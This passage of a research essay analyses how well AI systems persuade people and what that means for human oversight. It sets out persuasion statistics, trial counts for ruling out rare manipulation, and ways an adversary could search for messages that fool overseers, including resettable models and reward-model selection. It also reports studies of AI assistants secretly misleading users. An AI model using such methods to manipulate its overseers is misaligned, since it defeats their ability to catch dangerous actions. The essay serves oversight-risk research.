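$$\theta = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

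In the example this is 38/90, or 42%. The division leaves out people who would have said yes anyway, which can change the result a lot. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) reanalysed data on 56 televised election debates in seven countries. Watching a debate raised the share of people who voted as they had said they would by at most 0.7 percentage points, but the persuasion rate could be as high as 3%, because most voters would have done so anyway.

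The assumption that nobody is repelled looks weakest for manipulative messages. In *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), Jun and Lee point out that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance. Without the assumption, the persuasion rate in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 53%. The uncertainty is far greater when the two groups give similar answers. If half of each group says yes, the average effect is zero, but the message may have persuaded nobody, or it may have persuaded half of all participants and repelled the other half.

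This difficulty nearly disappears when almost nobody would say yes unprompted. If 0.1% of reviewers approve sabotaged code without any message and 2% approve it with one, the message switched between 1.9% and 2% of them, whatever one assumes about backlash. A good test for overseers therefore asks for an action that people rarely take unprompted. The worst-case rate is also easier to work with than the share of people switched, because it counts everyone who gives the adversary's answer, whatever their reason. The observed $p_1$ for any single message estimates a lower bound on the universal rate, if the attack class includes that message. Researchers can report $p_0$ beside it as the baseline.

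### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 10% in the example is invented, but the 48% comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants from an online survey pool in Britain typed messages to a partner who argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The partner was either a human or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

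The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each. The experts could win bonuses of £1,000. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points over the control group. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. After coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, so each of the 219 laypeople in the comparison was at least 4 points behind AI.

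The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It had been writing 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, those with more claims were also more persuasive, and false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants' belief that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

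This suggests that an organisation that employs overseers could take the easy precaution of limiting how much an AI system may write to them and how fast. But the slowed AI and the debaters tied only on average. They may have persuaded different people, and one may have moved a few people very far while the other moved many people slightly.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the mean donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues also split AI's lead over the canvassers into a 6-point increase in the share of people who gave anything and a 13-pence increase in the mean gift among those who gave. Most of the lead therefore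 seems to have come from larger gifts rather than new donors. Studies of manipulation need the same kind of breakdown, because an overseer's approval of a dangerous action is all-or-nothing, unlike the size of a gift.

The conversion figures are closer to what matters for oversight than the mean shift is. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various kinds of human persuader. A reader could not calculate these rates from the mean rise of 13.9 points alone. If 10% of opponents would have supported the position after a neutral conversation, AI caused between 38% and 48% of opponents to switch; if 20% would have, the range is 28% to 48%. The 48% is not a rate of manipulation, because some of these conversions were probably small moves across the scale's midpoint and policy questions have no agreed right answer.

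In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their views again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who replied, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The average would be about the same whether everybody kept about a seventh of their shift or one person in seven kept all of it. The second case would be much more worrying for an overseer with lasting responsibilities.

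### Susceptible people inside a subgroup

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared results across subgroups. They divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which gave 49 groups. In 45 of them, AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The size of the lead clearly varied with only two traits, initial agreement and knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among people who initially had fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who had fairly high agreement, perhaps partly because the latter had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

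These checks are good evidence that AI's lead does not depend on one unusual section of the public, but poor evidence about the most susceptible people. They compare AI with human persuaders, so a group that gives in easily to both would show only a small lead. Each group is also large enough for its average to hide a few extreme shifts. If ten of 1,000 people who know little about an issue moved by 90 points and the other 990 moved by 12, the mean shift would be about 12.8 points, the same as if everyone had moved by 12.8. The ten may also have nothing in common that a questionnaire would detect. They might have slept badly, or hold some private belief that one of the AI's arguments happened to fit.

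Subgroups are more useful with yes/no outcomes, because researchers can work out the bounds within each group and then combine them. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that this gives the tightest possible limits on how many people a treatment harms. Suppose half of all participants say yes with or without a message, so its average effect is zero. The message could have switched anywhere from 0% to 50% of people from no to yes. But suppose half of the participants are novices, among whom the message raises agreement from 10% to 90%, and half are experts, among whom it lowers agreement from 90% to 10%. It must then have switched 80% to 90% of the novices to yes and at most 10% of the experts, or 40% to 50% of people overall. The range narrows this much only because the groups happened to match who was susceptible.

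Repeated tests on the same person would provide more direct evidence. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments averaged between two and three conversations each. The main statistical model accounts for some people generally giving higher ratings than others, but not for some people being easier to persuade. Researchers could use the repeated conversations to estimate how much susceptibility varies, though two or three noisy changes of opinion are too few to identify any one person as especially easy to persuade.

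Participants who leave also make rare failures hard to measure. In the first three experiments, between 4% and 5% of people who talked to a partner never gave a usable final answer. Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI's average lead still holds after a conservative correction for this. An estimated failure rate of one in a thousand would not hold, because the missing group is more than 40 times as large as the group that failed. The researchers also dropped people who failed an attention check, which is sensible for estimating an average, but real overseers are sometimes inattentive too.

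### From campaign contact to chatbots

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. This fits Mercier's view that mass persuasion nearly always fails. But the average may have left something out, because they did find an effect in rare circumstances, such as when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to identify persuadable voters.

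*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested two Claude models on 10,417 people and found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements showing human advocates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models, and found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20 percentage points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were about 14 and 6.

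Much of the difference between zero and 20 points must come from the setting rather than from better AI. The advertisement also had an effect of 13.5 points in this setting, although campaign advertising does almost nothing in the field. Participants were paid to pay attention and gave their opinion on a policy minutes later. Kalla and Broockman looked at votes for candidates, among people who could ignore the campaign and who also heard from the other side. Someone whose job is to read what an AI system writes is also paid to pay attention, and is closer in this respect to the participants than to the voters.

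The second experiment also gives a lower bound on the share of people switched. Each chatbot argued against its participant's initial view, and the researchers recorded whether the participant ended up on the chatbot's side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued for a policy, the share of former opponents who supported it was 26 points higher than in the control group, with a standard error of nearly 6 points. So the conversation switched at least about a quarter of them, even if it repelled others. When the same model argued against a policy, the figure was 12 points. Participants who began as supporters may have been harder to persuade, or the model may have been worse at arguing that side.

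### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Proposals for amplification trees need evidence that failures are rare, and rare events require large samples. Suppose a message manipulates people at a rate $r$, and each trial uses a different, randomly chosen person. The probability of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ failures, set this probability to 5% and solve for $r$:

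$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an event never occurs in a sample of n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 people read a message and none of them gives the adversary's answer, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

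For 99% confidence the constant is 4.6 instead of 3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% then takes the smallest $n$ for which $0.999^n$ is less than 0.01:

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4602.9$$

Showing with 99% confidence that a model's attempts at manipulation succeed less than 0.1% of the time takes 4,603 trials without a single success. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a proposal for AI companies by Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, gives this threshold on each task as an example of what a company might have to show before claiming that a model cannot manipulate its staff.

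A sample of this size is affordable. AI persuaders held 6,489 conversations in Hackenburg's first two experiments. Those participants earned £12 an hour, so 4,603 one-hour sessions would cost about £55,000 in wages. But the tree described earlier, with 1,000 sub-questions and no error correction, needed an individual failure rate of about one in 100,000. Testing for that with 99% confidence would take about 460,500 sessions and cost £5.5 million at the same wage, and trained reviewers cost far more than survey participants.

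A message can also fail the test when its true success rate is well below the threshold. One that works on one person in 5,000, a fifth of the threshold rate, would produce at least one success in 4,603 trials about 60% of the time. A message has a 90% chance of passing only if its true rate is as low as one in 44,000. After a single success, researchers need about 6,600 trials in total to show the same limit, and they should decide before they start whether to continue if a success occurs.

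Honest mistakes increase the number of people a study needs. If 1% of reviewers approve the bad code when nobody has tried to influence them, a run of 4,603 trials without an approval will practically never happen, so researchers would have to compare a treatment group with a control group. To show with 99% confidence that the message adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the approval rate, they would need about 107,000 people in each group, even if both groups made exactly the same number of mistakes. This is a second reason to choose an action that people hardly ever take unprompted.

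Each trial also needs a new person. Suppose 5% of people always fall for a message and the rest never do, and a company tests it on 46 employees 100 times each. There is a 9% chance that none of the 46 is susceptible. The company would then record no successes in 4,600 trials, although the true rate is 50 times the threshold.

Medical researchers have long used the same arithmetic for side effects, and they treat a count of zero with caution. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. If an experiment on overseers records only whether a participant approved the code within the hour, it will count someone as resistant even if they go home, think over the AI's argument and approve similar code the following week.

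The limit covers only the messages that participants read. If 4,603 people all read one message and nobody gives in, that message is probably safe for similar people in similar conditions, but a different message might work on everyone. Spreading the same number of trials over more messages leaves fewer readers for each, which weakens the limit on any one message. With 100 messages and 46 readers each, zero successes would still be compatible, at 99% confidence, with any one message working on up to 9.5% of people. A limit that holds for all 100 messages at once would be 18%.

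Every chatbot conversation is different, so the trials test a way of producing messages, in which one model with one set of instructions talks to one kind of person. The limit then applies to the average conversation that system produces. It does not apply to the same model with new instructions or further training, or to an adversary that tests many messages and keeps only the best.

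## Fixed messages compared with messages found by search

An adversary that keeps only its best messages has to find out which ones work. It learns little from a fixed message, such as a leaflet, which is the same for every reader. It learns more in a conversation, where it can adapt to one person's responses. In a search, it learns across people by trying many messages, recording the results and using them to decide what to send next. Most experiments on AI persuasion include adaptive conversations but no search, so they measure $R(B)$ at a budget close to zero.

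### Adapting to one person

In the Google DeepMind experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the model could respond to whatever a participant typed, but the model and its instructions stayed the same for every participant within a condition. The model received no information about which arguments had worked on earlier participants.

A chatbot's instructions can greatly affect how well it persuades people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored product when they used a search page with sponsored placements, and 61.2% did when a chatbot tried to persuade them. The rate was 40.7% when the researchers told a chatbot to conceal its persuasive intent. Testing a few hand-written instructions can't show whether a search through thousands would find some that produce a much higher rate, or whether 61% is about as high as the rate goes.

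A chatbot can also adapt to things a person never types. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations, lasting six to eight minutes, with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. The model argued against an opinion the person had chosen to defend. In two of the conversations, it received the measurements after each turn and was told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. The participants learned only halfway through that the chatbot could use their measurements.

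While participants did not know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The odds of moving towards the chatbot were 3.2 times as high with sensing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The chatbot also always received the measurements together with instructions to adapt, so the study can't separate their effects. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with it off, and the blunter style may have persuaded people. Giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate would have been a useful control. The advantage in the ratings shrank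 to 0.33 points after the researchers revealed the sensing, but they always revealed it at the midpoint, so the order of the conversations could also explain the drop.

Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. Wei and colleagues cite large studies in which messages tailored to personal traits did little better than a strong general prompt. An overseer who types reveals less than someone wearing a headset, though an AI system could still record how long the overseer takes to reply.

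### Choosing the best of many messages

The gain from searching across people is easier to calculate. Suppose an adversary writes $n$ messages whose true average effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If it could measure every effect perfectly and keep the best message, it would expect to gain $z_n\sigma$ over an average message, where $z_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $z_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million, so each tenfold increase in the number of messages adds less than the one before.

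Real measurements are noisy. If $k$ people read each message and individual ratings have a standard deviation of $s$, the average rating for a message has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. The message with the highest score is then partly the best and partly the luckiest, and its expected true gain is

$$G = z_n\,\sigma \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2/k}}$$

The fraction is the correlation between measured effects and true ones.

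In a hypothetical search, an adversary tests 1,000 messages on 100 readers each. Ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. With perfect measurement, the adversary would gain $3.24 \times 2$, or 6.5 points. But the standard error for each message is 2.5 points, so the correlation between measured and true effects is only 0.62, and the real gain is about 4 points. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, quarter-hour sessions for the 100,000 participants would cost £300,000 in wages.

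The winning message would appear to be about 10 points better than average, but more than half of that lead would be luck. Researchers who search for a strong message therefore have to retest the winner on new people before reporting how well it works.

The same 100,000 participants could also test fewer messages more thoroughly, or more messages less thoroughly:

| Messages | Readers per message | Gain with perfect measurement | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain |
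|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.7 | 31.4 | 1.9 |

On these assumptions an adversary does better with 100 well-tested messages than with 10,000 that it has hardly tested at all.

The formula also helps to judge the small searches that researchers have run. In the secret Reddit experiment, where a model ranked 16 candidate replies, a perfect ranking would have gained about 1.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3 between the ranking and real persuasiveness, the gain would have been about half a standard deviation, or one point in the example above. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) instead used a bandit algorithm, a program that gradually favours whatever has earned the best results, to learn from participants' ratings which of four kinds of message to send. Four options leave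 little room for a search, and the ratings measured whether people found a message appropriate, relatable or useful, not whether it made them exercise.

Political advertising offers the best evidence on how much real messages differ in their effects. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. They had every experiment in the testing company's archive, so campaigns could not leave out the failures. The average advertisement for the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 percentage points right after viewing, and the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.3 points. For races below the presidency, the standard deviation was 0.5 points in 2020 and 1.4 in 2018, as corrected in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.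 The 2 points in the worked example is larger than all of these standard deviations. The best of 1,000 advertisements like those from the presidential race would beat the average one by only about a point.

Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether theories of persuasion could predict which advertisements would work best. They coded each advertisement for features such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or new facts about a candidate, but these features explained little of the variation in effects. Features that went with stronger effects in 2018 did not in 2020. An adversary would therefore still have to test messages rather than choose them by their features.

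### Rare messages outside the bell curve

Professional campaigners with similar ideas of what works in an advertisement wrote all 617 advertisements, so a small spread in the effects is weak evidence about more unusual messages. Suppose one message in a million raises ratings by 90 points, while the effects of the rest follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rare message barely changes the overall standard deviation. A researcher who fitted a bell curve to the other messages would place a 90-point effect 45 standard deviations above the mean and conclude that it was impossible. A test of 1,000 messages drawn at random would miss the rare message 99.9% of the time.

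In business experiments, rare large successes occur more often than a bell curve predicts. A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studied Microsoft's search engine Bing, where engineers test changes by showing them to a random share of users. An earlier version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), estimated from about 1,500 experiments that Bing's tails were so fat that the variance was infinite, meaning the measured spread would keep growing as engineers tried more ideas. With tails that fat, most of the total benefit comes from a few exceptional ideas, and the best strategy is to test many ideas on small samples, whereas a few large tests are better if tails are thin.

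The strategic point still applies, although changes to a search engine are not arguments and effects on a 100-point scale can't have infinite variance. In the table above, spreading the participants over 10,000 messages gave the worst result, but that design has a 1% chance of including the one-in-a-million message, compared with 0.01% for the design with 100 messages. Ten readers would be enough to notice it, since its 90-point lead would far exceed the 31 points or so that luck would produce.

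The best-of-$n$ formula also assumes that the adversary writes all its messages in advance. An adversary that learns as it goes can base each batch on the most effective message from the previous one. With perfect measurement, and if each new batch varied as much as the first, ten rounds of 100 messages would gain $10 \times 2.5 \times 2$, or 50 points, while 1,000 messages written at once would gain 6.5. The real gain from ten rounds would be much smaller, because variations on a good message tend to resemble it and there is a limit to how far people can be moved. But even a fraction of the 50 points would make step-by-step learning much more powerful than picking from a fixed pool.

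### An adversary trained on human choices

The clearest experiment with an adversary that learned to exploit people involved no arguments at all. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, considered training an adversary directly on human participants, but people respond too slowly and the training needs too many of them. They used a model of human behaviour instead:

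1. They collected records of people doing a simple task with no adversary.
2. They fitted a small recurrent neural network to these records. The network predicts a person's next choice from everything that has happened so far, which it condenses into a short list of numbers called its internal state.
3. They froze the network and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary decided what the simulated person would see or earn next, and received a reward when the simulated person did what it was aiming for.
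4. They set the trained adversary on new human participants. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's choices to keep its internal state up to date, and the adversary used that state to plan its next move.

The simulated people allowed the adversary to practice a great deal. For the first task, the researchers compared 18 versions of the adversary at nine stages of training, running each version 2,000 times against the network at each stage. Choosing the best version alone took 324,000 simulated participants. The researchers then tested that version on 157 people.

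| Task | People behind the model | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices on the target side | 50% with no preference |
| Holding back a key press | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned significantly more | Partner who repaid at random |

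The first task came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). A participant chooses between two squares 100 times and sees a smiley face worth one cent whenever a choice earns a reward. The adversary had to make people prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. It began by rewarding the target. Once a person had settled on the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where the person would not find them. If the person began choosing the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

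These tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, which it steered to the target 73% of the time. The same adversary had a 58% success rate against the model of human players, and the adversary trained on human data had a 55% success rate against Q-learning. Like the program that beat KataGo, each adversary depended on a search aimed at one opponent.

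In the second task, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 shapes, and it received no information about how a participant was doing. It was therefore searching for one way of treating everybody, which makes the result comparable to the universal rate. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that participants didn't become alert. Errors rose by 23%. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. That is reasonable if those people weren't trying, but it may also have removed the people who were most susceptible.

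The third task tested trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the partner repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did.

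Comparing the first result with a 50% baseline makes it look better than it is, because a hand-written rule could do about as well as the trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe one such rule, which they entered in the competition. It gave rewards on the target side in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when a participant tried the other side. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, close to the trained adversary's 70%, though the two were tested on different participants. The participants earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

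The hand-written rule beat every other entry, leading the best schedule fixed in advance by about 5 percentage points. This is a rare direct comparison of fixed and adaptive influence on the same task, and the best fixed schedule achieved most of the effect without adapting to anyone. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that schedules designed with mathematical models of choice were the most successful. The competition had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive schedules, which may explain why the two papers reach different conclusions about the value of models.

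The organisers also ran a kind of search themselves, using a method called successive rejects, which sends more participants to the entries that are doing well and drops the others. An adversary could use the same method to test messages with many fewer participants.

### From simple choices to arguments

Pressing one of two buttons for a cent is very different from judging an argument. In the first task, the adversary could place a reward on either side, both or neither before each choice, which gave it four options. A 50-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{200}$ possible versions, most of them gibberish. The participants also had nothing to go on except the rewards, which the adversary controlled, while someone reading an argument has beliefs about the subject, can check facts and may wonder why the writer wants them to agree.

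A model of how people respond to text would also be harder to build. Dezfouli and colleagues warn of "extrapolation error", which occurs when an adversary pushes a model into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions are poor. Their adversary reached 76.4% against the network but 70% against people, although differences between the participant groups could explain some of the gap. A search for unusual messages would go much further outside the training data, so an attack that works on the model may fail on a person.

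People also varied widely around the 70% average. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the first two tasks using networks of only four units. In the first task, the adversary shifted the preference that a fitted network settles on when a choice keeps going unrewarded. The shift was equivalent to raising the probability of choosing one side from about 44% to 75%. But 36% of participants were resistant. Baseline tendencies predicted how susceptible people were, with a correlation of −0.60, and the resistant participants started out nearly indifferent between the options.

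If such predictions work on new people, an adversary could use them to pick targets, and an employer could use them to pick overseers. But part of the correlation may be a statistical artefact. If researchers measure susceptibility as a change from the baseline, people with an extreme baseline will tend to show a large change because extreme measurements are usually followed by more ordinary ones.

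Two other studies modelled people's trust in an AI assistant, which is closer to what an overseer has to judge. In *Learning to Lie*, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant harmed the team's decisions by using a model of how the team's trust rose and fell, both when the model was based on earlier research and when it was fitted to data.

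In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues had 225 people identify birds with an AI's help and made the AI err on five of the first 16 images. People relied on the AI less afterwards if its errors were on birds they felt sure about. The researchers then built a program that estimates a person's hidden level of trust and times its attacks accordingly, but they evaluated it on existing datasets of human behaviour, not on new participants. Both studies concern when to mislead someone, and the researchers didn't search for the most effective wording in either.

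### Resettable models of people

In an amplification tree built from models of a person, an adversary may be able to try a message on a model, return it to exactly the state it was in before, and try another. No experimenter has ever been able to do this with a human participant, because reading one manipulative message changes the participant and probably makes them warier of the next. Experimenters avoid this problem by recruiting new people, but then they learn what works on people in general and very little about any one of them.

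An experimenter gets a single yes or no from person $i$ after message $m$, and never learns the probability $p_i(m)$. An adversary that can reset a model of that person can estimate this probability closely by sending the same message 1,000 times, then do the same for other messages. It can also run the model without any message to see which answers the message changed. The differences between readers that cut the gain from 6.5 points to 4 in the worked example would disappear.

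Resets help even more in a conversation. Suppose the adversary wants to plan five turns and has ten possible replies at each, which makes 100,000 complete conversations. If it saves the model's state before each turn, tries all ten replies and continues from the most promising one, it needs only 50 tries. This can miss plans that start badly and end well, but the adversary can go back and explore those too. An adversary talking to a human cannot return to the third turn after a mistake in the fourth.

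Speed adds to the advantage. An adversary that could query a model 1,000 times a second would make 86 million attempts in a day, compared with the 200,000 a year that Christiano expected from a person. The extra attempts add only a few points under the bell curve, but a million random attempts have a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-million message, compared with 0.1% for the experiment's 1,000 messages. An adversary with the model's internal parameters may also be able to calculate, instead of guessing, which changes to a message would bring the model closer to the answer the adversary wants.

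Researchers already run small versions of this procedure on simulated people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares 84 human cases with about 250 simulated cases per dataset, in which the researchers chose the listener's starting state. They could restart the simulated listeners as often as they liked, whereas each human conversation happened once.

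An experimenter uses a simulated listener as a stand-in for the people they want to learn about. In a tree made of models, the model is itself the overseer, so a message that fools it has succeeded even if it wouldn't fool the person the model imitates. In HCH the copies are exact, so a message that fools a copy would also fool the person.

Not every adversary would have this access. The system that wrote the hundred-page design document might get one attempt and never learn how the tree responded. It would have much more information if its developers trained it on the tree's verdicts, because each round of training would act as a query with feedback. Someone could also steal a copy of the model, or the adversary might know enough about the person to build its own.

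Developers can make a search harder by limiting queries, withholding verdicts and protecting the model's parameters. They can also vary what each copy has read before a question arrives, so that a message tuned to one state may fail in another. This does little against a message that works on the person in almost any state.

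## How strong the persuaders in the experiments were

A search can find only messages that the persuader is able to write and willing to send. AI researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Persuasion studies have done fairly little of it, so each one measures how a model performs with particular instructions, training and permissions.

The same model can look like a strong or weak persuader. It might move people by 8 points if researchers tell it to be persuasive, by 11 points with better instructions, and not at all if it refuses to argue the case. An AI system with its own reasons to mislead an overseer would not refuse or need anyone to write its instructions.

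A persuader's strength in an experiment depends on which model the researchers use, what instructions they give it, whether it refuses, whether it has been trained on the results of persuasion attempts, what information it has about its target, and whether it is allowed to lie.

### Model, instructions and personal information

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest test of these factors. In three experiments over the preceding winter and spring, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in Britain. They used the standard design, with ratings from 0 to 100 and a control group, and tested 19 models on 707 political positions. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The table gives average effects compared with the control group.

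| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large mass of text. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by more than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase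 in computing power.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it to be as persuasive as it could. An instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked 27% better, the largest gain from prompting. Two instructions used established psychological techniques: appealing to the person's own moral values, and drawing out their views first. Both did worse than the basic one. In the Google DeepMind experiment, telling the model to manipulate also changed few outcomes. Experimenters evidently can't reliably guess which instruction will be the most persuasive.

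Personal information helped very little, with no method of using it adding more than one point. Some models had the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and some also had details such as age, ideology and party. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. If those theories are right, the personalised rate might be close to the universal one. But someone who has these details still knows little about which argument would work on the person, and an adversary with a resettable copy of the person could find that out by trial and error.

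### A reward model that picks each reply

The experiment closest to a search for effective text used a *reward model*, a program that scores a persuader's replies by how well it expects them to work:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, together with how far each participant's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to a given point.
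3. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

On two open models from the Llama family, this raised the average effect by about a third. The researchers put the largest gain from post-training methods at 51%. Leading commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their replies are so similar that the reward model has little to choose between. The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this made no detectable difference.

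With the reward model, the smaller Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) warn in the university's press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, that small, widely available models can match huge proprietary ones. Anyone who wanted a persuader without a company's safeguards could build one by combining such a model with a reward model.

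The measured gain of 2.3 points came from modest optimisation. One could extend it to stronger optimisation by assuming that choosing replies turn by turn works like choosing once among 12 whole conversations. The expected best of 12 draws from a bell curve is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the differences the reward model could detect would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would then gain 4.6 points, and choosing among a million would gain 6.9.

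There are three reasons not to trust those figures. First, the researchers never varied only the number of candidates. When they raised it from 12 to 20 between the second and third experiments, the gain on commercial models rose from nothing to 0.8 points, but the set of models also changed. Second, reward models make mistakes. The highest-scoring reply among 12 is probably quite good, but the highest-scoring reply among a million may be one whose score is badly wrong, so the real gain could stop growing or even reverse. Third, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may have psychological limits that no message can overcome.

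The extrapolation could equally be too low. All the candidates at a given turn came from one model under one instruction, and the researchers call their estimate "likely a lower bound" because the reward model never chose between instructions. They also didn't use the results to train a better persuader and repeat the process. If the effects of messages have fat tails, a bell curve fitted to a dozen ordinary replies can't reliably predict the effect of the best of a million replies.

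The researchers also estimated how persuasive the strongest combination of model, instruction, personal information and post-training could be. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations raised agreement by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, they raised it by 26.1 points. Even these larger effects are averages, and they cover only the combinations the researchers tested.

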